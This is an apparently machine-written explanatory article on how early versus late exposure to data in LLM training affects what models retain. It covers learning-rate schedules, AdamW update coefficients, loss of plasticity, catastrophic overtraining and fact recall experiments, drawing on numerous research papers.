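# How the Timing of Data Exposure in Training Shapes What a Language Model Knows and How It Behaves

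## The stages of training and how to compare early with late exposure

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages, on trillions of words, and choose which text goes into each stage. Suppose a developer removes every document on a subject such as virology from the first and longest stage, then adds the documents back during the last tenth of training, or even later, while the model is learning to act as an assistant. Would the resulting model differ from one that saw those documents in the first stage?

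A developer who withholds hazardous material needs to know how easily later training can put it back. A developer who wants to add a skill or a habit of behaviour would rather add it late, to avoid redoing the expensive first stage. To answer either developer, we need to know how training works and be careful about what it means for early and late exposure to be "the same".

### How training runs

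A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9. After each batch of text, an optimiser computes the gradient, which lists how the average loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new weights equal the old weights minus η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate and sets how far one batch can move the weights.

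Developers vary the learning rate over the run according to a schedule. Usually the rate climbs from near zero during a short warmup, stays at or near a peak for a long time, and decays towards the end.

For one complete run with published settings, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe an open model with 16 billion weights:

| Stage | Material | Amount | Peak learning rate |
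|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | A mix richer in mathematics, code and reasoning | about 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context training, part one | Long documents | about 194 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context training, part two | Mathematics, code and reasoning | about 20 billion tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
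| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked demonstrations | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with checkable instructions | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first four rows all use next-token prediction, and pretraining accounts for about 96% of their tokens. Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, keeps the same objective but runs for a shorter time, with a falling learning rate and a richer mix of data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found published models that spent from 2% to 20% of training on it. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion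 in midtraining, or 11% of the total.

These stages produce a base model. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a finished base model on chosen documents, though usage varies. Instella-MoE's developers apply the term to their long-context stages, which come before they call the base model finished. Liu, Neubig and Xiong reserve it for a complete switch from general to specialised text.

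Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues to predict tokens, but on demonstrations of good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation, developers keep a frozen copy of the model and define r(y) as the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for an answer y to the copy's. The loss is −log σ(β[r(better) − r(worse)]), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. For Instella-MoE, each step used 64 prompts with eight answers each, and the update raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt.

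The order and size of these stages vary more than the table shows. K2-Horizon's developers ran reinforcement learning first, on five separate copies of the flagship model, then merged the copies and only then applied supervised fine-tuning, on 330 billion tokens, three times as many as Instella-MoE's midtraining used. The stages also overlap in content. Instella-MoE's pretraining corpus already includes text in the style of fine-tuning demonstrations, and the K2-Horizon team put transcripts of AI agents at work into midtraining instead of saving them for the end. Claims about "late" exposure should therefore include a token count and a learning rate, which can't be inferred from the name of the stage.

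### Four meanings of "the same effect"

The easiest sense of equivalence to test is whether early and late exposure produce equal scores immediately after training. Researchers train one model with the material early and another with it late, then give both the same benchmark. Most published comparisons do this, measuring accuracy or loss on held-out text. Loss is more sensitive for small models, whose accuracy on hard questions is close to chance.

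Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one is less able to use the facts it learned. A model may complete a sentence it has seen many times but fail when a question reverses the fact or requires combining it with another. If the benchmark questions closely resemble the late-stage documents, a model that saw the data late can match the score of one that saw it early, yet do worse on other questions. Testing for this requires questions that differ in form from anything in the added text.

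It also matters whether an ability survives later training. Almost every model is trained further after it acquires a given ability, and that training can erode the ability. Instella-MoE scored 77.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after midtraining, but only 62.8 after the long-document stage. Training on a further 20 billion tokens with plenty of mathematics raised the score to 81.5 but modestly reduced the model's ability to handle long inputs. The score after midtraining was not enough on its own to predict how much the next stage would lower it.

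In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) measured how well models performed right after training on a subject separately from how much of that performance survived later training. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in anywhere from none to all of a small corpus about music. They then trained every model on the music corpus until its loss stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens about chemistry. Before the chemistry fine-tuning, the models had almost the same loss on music, however much of the music corpus they had seen in pretraining. Afterwards, those that had seen more of it in pretraining retained more of their performance on music.

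The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, which might explain the result. So Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model saw the music corpus exactly once, part of it in pretraining and the rest afterwards. Moving more of it into pretraining made the immediate loss worse but the loss after chemistry training better. So when the amount of music data is fixed, the best split depends on when the loss is measured. Feng and colleagues used very small models and measured loss rather than performance on tasks, although a broader comparison at one billion weights found an effect in the same direction. The later training was ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning would affect the two kinds of model.

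The last meaning is equal cost. Two routes may reach the same score at very different prices. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), developers who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to perform as well in a specialised field as a smaller model that saw the field's data in pretraining. The larger model costs more to run, and with enough use, the extra cost exceeds the price of pretraining the smaller one. Fine-tuning is cheaper for a developer who is still experimenting with what data to add, because each new attempt at early exposure requires a new pretraining run.

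### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The first quantity to control is the total dose, which is the number of tokens of the studied material that each model sees. It is the easiest to change by accident, and the arithmetic below shows why.

Repetition is distinct from dose. Ten passes over 50 million tokens and one pass over 500 million give equal doses, but repeating the smaller set makes the model more likely to memorise particular documents. Repetition is hard to avoid when a small specialised corpus is concentrated in a late stage. Liu, Neubig and Xiong avoided it in a run of 128 billion tokens by introducing each kind of material late enough that their supply would last to the end. Code entered after about 12.6 billion tokens, mathematics after about 42 billion, and instructions and question-answering text after about 84 billion. As a result, a comparison between code and instructions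 in their main results is also a comparison between an early start and a late one.

The learning rate is hard to separate from timing, because under a decaying schedule the model learns from a document at a lower rate if the document is moved later. Developers also decay the rate at different points. K2-Horizon's flagship model was trained at its peak rate until the end of pretraining, and the rate then fell to a tenth of the peak in the first part of midtraining. The models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) had a constant rate for most of their midtraining of 1.26 trillion tokens, and it dropped to zero in the final part. Instella-MoE's rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining, then rose to half the peak for midtraining. Data placed in "the last tenth of training" would therefore be learned under a different schedule in each case. The schedule also affects the stages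 that follow, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports. A developer asking what would happen in an ordinary run can let the rate fall and count that as part of late exposure, but a researcher asking whether timing itself matters has to hold the rate constant.

Late stages also tend to present material in a different format. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Nemotron-4 models trained on 8 trillion tokens in general pretraining and 1 trillion in midtraining. The midtraining data was mostly text the models had already seen, with a small portion of question-and-answer examples added. If one model sees a subject as web pages in pretraining, another sees it as questions and answers in midtraining, and the test consists of questions, the second model has already practiced the test's format. Using the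 same documents at both stages, or giving every model the same practice with the format, would remove this advantage.

Removing text also leaves less to train on. The developer can accept a shorter run, add new text, or repeat some of what remains, and each choice produces a slightly different control. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI affects the behaviour of models with 6.9 billion weights. They repeated some of the remaining text, so their filtered corpus of 500 billion tokens contained 453.5 billion distinct ones. Their filtered model therefore lacks the removed text and has also seen some other text twice. When researchers add text instead, they can train a control model on the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text, as Liu and colleagues did in their midtraining experiments.

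Finally, two runs on identical data will differ if they start from different random weights or read the documents in a different order. A random seed fixes those choices, and repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Pretraining is so expensive that researchers often repeat only the later stages. The midtraining study averaged over five seeds for each fine-tuning dataset, which measures the variation due to chance in fine-tuning but little of the variation from pretraining. Tice and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different seeds; each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

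### The arithmetic of dose

A dose can be an absolute number of tokens or a share of all training tokens so far, and a given absolute dose can be a large share or a negligible one. Take 500 million tokens:

- Of a run of 49 billion tokens, it is 500 million ÷ 49 billion, or about 1%.
- Of a run of 550 billion tokens, it is about 0.09%.
- Of a run of 4 trillion tokens, it is 0.0125%.

Keeping the share at 1% in the longest of these runs would take 40 billion tokens, eighty times the original 500 million. K2-Horizon's flagship processes about 34 million tokens in each update, so 500 million tokens would fill about fifteen of the 450,000 updates in its pretraining. When an experiment forks a model after 49 billion tokens and finds a strong effect from 500 million, those 500 million are a far larger share of training than they would be in a commercial-scale run.

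The percentage reported for a dataset also depends on which total it is measured against. In the 550-billion-token runs of Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens of synthetic text made up 0.09% of the whole run but 1% of the 50-billion-token midtraining stage that contained them. Two papers that both report "1%" may therefore have used amounts that differ tenfold.

Researchers often pick a mixing share, such as 1%, and apply it either throughout training or only at the end. This changes the dose as well as the timing, because the dose is the share multiplied by the number of tokens trained on in that period. In the same runs, 1% throughout training is roughly 5.5 billion of 550 billion tokens, while 1% in midtraining alone is 500 million of 50 billion. The model with exposure throughout therefore receives eleven times the dose.

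If the late model shows an equal or larger effect from an eleventh of the dose, then the late tokens had a larger average effect per token. If the model with exposure throughout shows the larger effect, the cause could be the early start or the extra 5 billion tokens, and these two runs are not enough to tell which.

Equalising the number of tokens in early and late exposure can change how concentrated the data is. Fitting 5.5 billion tokens into a 50-billion-token stage means raising their share from 1% to 11%, and the share itself can affect the results. Liu and colleagues varied both the starting point and the share of code in models of 70 and 160 million weights. A mix of 80% code gave the best results on code if it began early. If it began after 105 billion tokens, it did much worse than a mix of 10% code.

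Their runs include a comparison in which the amount of code cannot explain the difference in loss. One model had 10% code from 42 billion tokens onwards, another 20% from 63 billion, and a third 30% from 84 billion. If each ran to the full 128 billion tokens, they saw about 8.6, 13 and 13.2 billion tokens of code. The two models that started on code later saw more of it but ended with a higher loss on it. That points to timing, or to the higher concentration of code and lower learning rate that came with a later start.

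Swapping the order of the data comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of the final window of pretraining, gave two copies of one model the same two blocks of text, 500 million tokens each, in opposite orders, so the copies differed only in when they saw each block.

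## How a batch's place in the schedule changes what it leaves behind

Two copies of a model trained on the same blocks of text in opposite orders end up with different weights. Later updates partly overwrite earlier ones, which favours the most recent data. But early data shapes the network while it is still close to random, and later training builds on the result. The learning-rate schedule changes the strength of both effects, and we can calculate part of its influence on overwriting from the optimiser's update rule.

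### How much of an update survives

Most developers train language models with an optimiser called AdamW, which does two things at each step. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ, where η is the current learning rate and λ is a setting called weight decay. It then subtracts η times a move u, which is a running average of recent gradients divided by their typical size. If θ(t) stands for the model's weights after step t, the rule is:

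θ(t) = [1 − η(t)λ] θ(t−1) − η(t) u(t)

Each later step shrinks all of θ, including the part that came from update t. After the final step T, that part equals −c(t)u(t), with the coefficient

c(t) = η(t) × [1 − η(t+1)λ] × [1 − η(t+2)λ] × … × [1 − η(T)λ]

The first factor is largest when the learning rate is high. The product after it is largest for late updates, because fewer shrinking steps follow them. With a constant learning rate, only the product varies, so the last update has the largest coefficient. With a decaying rate, later updates have a larger product but a smaller first factor.

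Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, with no warmup, and let s be the fraction of the run completed. Because each ηλ is tiny, the product is very close to exp(−K(1−s)²/2), where K is the peak learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps. The coefficient is then proportional to (1−s) exp(−K(1−s)²/2). Its derivative is zero where 1−s = 1/√K. For K = 3, the coefficient peaks about 42% of the way through the run, and by the 90% point it has fallen to about 28% of that peak.

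The table gives each coefficient as a percentage of the largest one under the same schedule, for K = 3:

| Point in the run | Linear decay to zero | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64% | 5% |
| 25% | 92% | 11% |
| 42% | 100% | 18% |
| 75% | 65% | 47% |
| 90% | 28% | 74% |
| 99% | 3% | 97% |

The last tenth of the updates accounts for about 2% of the sum of the coefficients under linear decay and 27% under a constant learning rate. Data on a subject held back until the last tenth of training would therefore move the weights far less under linear decay, even if the amount of data were the same.

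These figures measure change in the parameters, not in behaviour. A small move can alter an answer if later updates don't disturb it, and later updates in the opposite direction can cancel a large move. The formula also treats the moves u as fixed, although a different batch at step t would change every later gradient.

Giving the last batches so little influence benefits the model as a whole. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Straight to Zero* that a high learning rate early on moves the model away from its random starting point, while a falling rate later averages over more updates, so that the noise of single batches cancels out. Their model with 610 million weights reached a lower loss when trained on 80 tokens per weight with linear decay to zero than on 200 tokens per weight with decay to only a tenth of the peak rate.

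Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for changes in the influence of training examples over the course of training. They used the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion weights and 154 saved checkpoints per run, and calculated how much closer each example brought a model to its final weights, θ*. If an update moves the current weights θ by Δ, the squared distance to θ* falls by 2Δ·(θ* − θ) − |Δ|². In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. For most of the first 70,000 steps, no more than about 1% of examples pushed the model away from its final weights, compared with 8–10% near the end of training.

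The kind of text that contributed most also changed. Literature moved the model towards its final weights more early in training, and science and technology did so more later. Nishida and colleagues sampled equal numbers of examples from each subject area at every checkpoint, so a change in the mix of the corpus can't explain the shift. But their estimates are rougher for early training. In the smallest model, the estimates from saved checkpoints had a correlation of 0.62 with the exact step-by-step values early in training and 0.95 late. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, although these models were trained with an Adam-type optimiser. Like the AdamW coefficients, it measures movement in the weights.

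### Re-scoring a finished model on its own training data

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) calculated a finished model's loss on each batch of its training data and plotted it against the batch's position in training. They call the result a training re-evaluation curve. All the batches were random draws from one corpus, so on average they differed only in when the model had read them. The curve has a valley, whereas it would be flat if the model retained every batch equally. The finished model predicts early batches about as well as text it has never seen, and predicts batches from some later stretch of training noticeably better.

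The researchers hypothesized that a developer should put the most valuable data in that valley. To test this, they trained each 610-million-weight model on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code blend, 30% of which came from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code. The general text included nothing from GitHub. They trained ten models for each of three learning-rate schedules, placing the code blend in a different tenth of the run each time, and then measured loss on held-out text from the blend.

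Under all three schedules, the best slot for the code blend was where the re-evaluation curve was lowest, and using that slot also beat spreading the blend evenly over the run. This was clearest when the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The best slot came before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly afterwards and made the last 30% look like the ideal place for good data. With linear decay to zero, the re-evaluation curve was lowest near the end of training but rose again in the final steps.

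The valley's position depends mainly on the optimiser's timescale, τ, which is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps (1/K in the notation above). This is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. Changing the batch size, learning rate or weight decay had the same effect on the curve whenever it changed τ by the same amount. A larger τ moved the valley earlier. Models from 111 million to 3.3 billion weights had nearly the same curve when they had similar timescales and read 20 tokens per weight, though their training computation varied a thousandfold.

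That regularity lets a developer predict the curve before training. An early update loses its effect as the rest of the network changes around it, so the coefficients c alone are not enough to predict the curve. Bergsma and colleagues modelled the depth of the curve at point s as √c × sᵐ, where a larger exponent m discounts early training more heavily. They fitted m = 1.4 × (tokens per weight)^0.164 × τ^(−0.45) using models with 111 million weights. The formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured curves for models up to 3.3 billion weights.

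In the earlier example, K = 3, so τ is one third, and at 20 tokens per weight m is about 3.75. The predicted valley, which marks the data the final model still predicts well, is then about 89% of the way through training. The updates with the largest coefficients, which moved the final weights furthest, come earlier, at 42%.

The low point on the curve shows the best place for the batch within one training setup, but a lower curve in one setup than in another does not mean a better model. Low loss on a batch the model has already read can come from memorised passages as well as useful learning. The curve dipped most in runs with few tokens per weight, where the researchers think memorisation plays a larger part. The full ten-slot test also used only one model size and one kind of special data.

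### Saving the best data for the end

Many developers save their best data for when the learning rate falls. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), for example, held the rate constant through the main part of training, then switched to a separate high-quality corpus for 100 billion tokens while the rate fell to a tenth of its value. This schedule, with the usual warmup at the start, is called warmup-stable-decay.

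A rapid fall in loss during the decay makes the practice seem natural, but it is poor evidence that the model is learning unusually much from what it reads then. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, describe a picture of training in which much of that fall has little to do with the data. In this picture, the weights travel along a river valley. At a high learning rate, they bounce between the valley's sides while also moving downstream. When the rate falls, they settle towards the river, and the loss drops to reflect progress they had already made.

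Experiments with the data itself give mixed results. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two schedules for training a small language model, each with and without extra curated data in the final tenth of training. The warmup-stable-decay schedule with curated data had the best benchmark score, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, adding curated data gave a slightly lower score than leaving it out. The report suggests that the model needed time to adjust to the new data and that the learning rate may by then have been too low.

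Bergsma and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta added the training questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at the end of training. The model with 8 billion weights improved strongly on the benchmark, but the one with 405 billion didn't. For the larger model, this last phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it lasted about three updates, with a learning rate that started at 8 × 10⁻⁷ and fell to zero. Those updates could hardly have moved the weights. This explanation came after the fact, though, and the larger model may also have had less left to learn from school mathematics.

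They also ran their own test on a model with 3.9 billion weights that had finished training on 900 billion tokens. They raised the learning rate again and trained it on another 18 billion tokens, inserting 1.3 billion tokens of a math-rich blend either halfway through or at the end. Inserting the blend halfway through worked slightly better at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, even with the halfway placement, the model was worse at mathematics text than before the extra training.

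*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 runs, gives the most direct evidence that whether data works better early or late depends on the learning rate schedule. The main experiments took a model with 630 million weights, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed number of them about mathematics. The mathematics either came in one pure block at the end or started earlier, mixed with web text. The earlier mixture gave a lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate decayed throughout the additional training, but the pure block at the end was best when the rate stayed constant. A model of a different design with 3 billion weights showed the same reversal.

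That pattern fits the coefficients. A decaying learning rate weakens the effect of late data, while a constant rate strengthens it because fewer updates follow. The researchers got the best results by keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and letting it decay only near the end. In all 19 of their sweeps, the best decay took up the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. The best share of new data in the mix also depends on when that data starts, as Liu and colleagues found for midtraining.

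The final batches therefore have little influence because the learning rate is low, not because they come last. A developer who adds a subject in the last steps of a learning-rate decay may leave little trace of it, but anyone who has the weights can later restart training on the same documents at a higher rate and leave a much larger one.

### What early data fixes in place

Early training can restrict later learning, an effect the coefficients don't capture. A network has lost plasticity when it learns new material less well than a freshly initialized network would from the same training. Forgetting means losing an ability it already had. Either can happen without the other, so experiments have to measure them separately.

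Loss of plasticity is easiest to see in image classifiers. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported that networks trained on blurred images for long enough before switching to sharp ones never became as accurate as networks trained only on sharp images. They called the sensitive early phase a critical learning period, after the periods in animal development when deprivation does lasting damage. Similarly, a network that is warm-started, meaning it is first trained on a small part of its dataset, ends up less accurate than one that has all the data from the start.

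Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced both effects with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network trained first on degraded images, or on only 1,000 clean ones, for a varying number of passes, and then on the full clean dataset for 160 passes. The longer the first phase lasted, the lower the final accuracy. However, the learning rate fell by 3% with every pass, so a network that spent 140 passes on degraded images started on the clean ones at about a seventieth of the initial rate (0.97¹⁴⁰ = 0.014).

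When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value at the switch, the warm-starting gap disappeared and the critical-period gap nearly did. Much of the seemingly permanent loss of plasticity was therefore due to a learning rate that was too low. Some damage was harder to remove. If only certain classes had begun with degraded images, the network kept misclassifying images from the clean classes as belonging to the degraded ones, even when its overall accuracy was high. These are small image networks that train on the same data many times, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models that train on most documents once.

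Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found that speech recognition models almost completely forgot their first language after switching to a second, with no loss of plasticity. They designed the study to imitate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. They trained models with 109 million weights to transcribe one language, then switched abruptly to another, using about 1,000 hours of speech for each. They left out the usual final decay of the learning rate because it could have preserved early learning by making later weight updates smaller.

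In the main example, a model was trained on German speech for 8,400 updates and then only on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9%. It scores 25.4% when given scrambled audio, so it had in effect lost its ability to transcribe German. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, against 93.7% for a model trained only on French, so the early German did not impair its learning of French.

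Yet when Plantinga and colleagues trained the model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8% fewer than a model that had started with English before French, so the advantage came from the earlier German training and not just from having switched languages before. The traces of German were concentrated in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the audio, since swapping those layers with the French-only model's shrank the advantage more than swapping any others. A test of German transcription after the French training would not have detected these traces. The reduction in updates is modest, however, and low-level features of sound may persist in a way that facts in text do not.

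Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether bad early training data does less lasting harm to larger models. They first trained simple image classifiers for 30,000 updates, either on the real task or on images with random labels. All the classifiers then trained for another 120,000 updates, three quarters of which were on the real task. Small networks that began with random labels were still less accurate at the end than those that began with the real task, even though they had forgotten most of the random labels, so forgetting and loss of plasticity occurred together. Wide networks ended up almost equally accurate whichever way they began.

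Their language experiments are less convincing. Models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights were trained for the first half on either English or something else (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, they were all trained on a mix of 75% English and 25% of the other material. At every size, the models that hadn't started with English ended with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to early data using up capacity that was hard to reassign.

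But English made up 87.5% of training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others. That 2.3-fold difference could account for the gap by itself. The largest model was also trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight, so it is unlikely to have run out of capacity. The proposed remedy replaces 30% of all updates, from the start, with batches from a fixed sample of the later English data. It lowered the loss on English, but it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%. An experiment that kept the total amount of English equal would be needed to show that the early timing helped.

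Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues compared timing more cleanly in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026). Their special data contained no language. Each example listed operations on a stack, a pile of symbols where only the top item can be added or removed, and the model had to predict what remained in the pile. The researchers pretrained a model with 135 million weights on 2.7 billion tokens of educational web text. They added a block of stack data, equal to about 1% of those tokens, before, during or after pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to answer questions that require several facts in sequence.

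Training on the stack data first raised scores by up to 3.9 points out of 100 on MuSiQue, the hardest set of questions. Blocks of stack data inserted partway through pretraining helped less, and a block after pretraining gave no average improvement, even at the best of several learning rates. The stack training had its own optimiser, and the main learning-rate schedule paused while it ran, so learning-rate decay can't explain why the later blocks helped less.

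Forgetting doesn't explain this result, and loss of plasticity may not either. The later models may have learned the stack task just as well but had less language training afterwards in which to use it. The final block may also have disturbed what the model had just learned about language. On an artificial task that required following four links in a chain, a smaller model given stack training after language pretraining was less accurate than one with no stack training. The benefit of this kind of data seems to depend on what the model learns next.

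### When long pretraining makes a model fragile

Pretraining can also affect later stages just by going on for a long time. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. On several benchmarks it was no better than the one from 1.5 trillion. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

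They did not see this effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still show it with more training, since these had trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as in tokens read, so Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The more tokens a model had read, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had read more tokens. The gains from extra pretraining outweighed this greater sensitivity only up to a point.

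In a simplified mathematical model of how this could happen, a small linear network learns features one at a time, strongest first. If noise of size γ disturbs a network of dimension d after training, having learned one more feature of strength σ changes the loss by at least (2dγ² − σ)σ. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning each new one raises the disturbed network's loss, because the noise has another feature to damage and the feature contributes little. With larger disturbances, this starts earlier in training. A low learning rate during fine-tuning can delay it, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

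*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that learning-rate decay explains catastrophic overtraining better than the number of tokens alone. In gradient descent, from which AdamW derives, training at learning rate η is known to hold the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it curves around the current weights) near 2/η, at least as a tendency. A lower rate therefore lets the model settle into a sharper region, where a step of a given size does more damage.

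The researchers estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights of saved checkpoints and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models with warmup-stable-decay schedules, Apertus (8 billion weights) and SmolLM3 (3 billion), sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Until then, the shift that fine-tuning caused in the model's internal representations had also stayed level.

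The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The timing also doesn't fully explain why the small controlled models became more fragile with more tokens, since they all ended at a learning rate of zero. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which may reconcile the two findings, but neither study tests this.

Both groups describe overtraining mainly as forgetting. The overtrained model is, if anything, easier to change, and fine-tuning removes more of what it knew. Rofin and colleagues also found that when copies of a model were fine-tuned to the same training loss, those fine-tuned at a lower learning rate kept more of their general ability. The drop in OLMo-1B's instruction-following suggests that overtraining can also make the new task harder to learn, perhaps because the task relies on abilities that fine-tuning has damaged.

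One response is to leave out the learning rate decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared models whose learning rate fell to zero, fell to a tenth of its peak, or stayed at its peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ to the end. After fine-tuning, the models trained without decay scored higher on average across tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and general knowledge.

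Weight decay, the λ in the AdamW rule, also affects how well a model learns from later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. They measured plasticity as the score on each new task after fine-tuning, and did not focus on what the models forgot. With 20 tokens per weight, the best average on reasoning tasks came from λ = 1.0, ten times the usual setting. With 140 tokens per weight, λ = 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the better model after fine-tuning, so a developer choosing between the two by pretraining loss would have picked the worse one to fine-tune.

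## Facts learned in pretraining and facts learned afterwards

A comparison of early and late facts has to test four abilities separately: storing a fact, recalling it when asked, reversing it and combining it with another. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) includes an invented person, Marcus Halloway, who can serve as an example. Suppose the training text includes these facts about him: he was born on June 14, 1967, he studied linguistics at Northgate University, and Delia Crane is his friend. Another document gives Crane's birthplace as Ashford.

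A model has stored the first fact if it can finish the sentence "Marcus Halloway was born on" as the document does. It can recall the fact if it also answers "When was Marcus Halloway born?", a question it has never seen. To reverse the fact, it must produce Halloway's name when given his birth date and university. To combine facts, it must answer "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" This is called a two-hop question because the answer depends on one fact about Halloway and another about his friend Crane, whom the question doesn't name.

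### Facts that a model can recite but not recall

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) made clear the gap between storing facts and recalling them. It tested whether models answer questions by using what they have read or by repeating answers to similar questions in the training data. Web text can't settle this because it may contain the question. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

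In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The models predicted the first token of each attribute in these biographies with over 99% accuracy, but after fine-tuning they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Such a model could recite Halloway's biography but couldn't answer a question about where he studied. Neither a model with 682 million weights nor 1,350 passes over the biographies solved the problem.

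Varied text did:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). In models that had seen one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only at the word just before the employer's name. At earlier words, its accuracy was about 2%. These models had linked the employer to the whole preceding text instead of to the person's name, which is all that a question supplies. In models trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, a probe could identify nearly all the attributes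 as soon as the person's name had appeared.

The experiment shows that late practice in answering questions can't make a fact usable if the model stored it in an unusable form. It doesn't compare early facts with late ones, since the biographies came first in all these runs. But when the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography each. Questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, though, far more than in any ordinary pretraining corpus.

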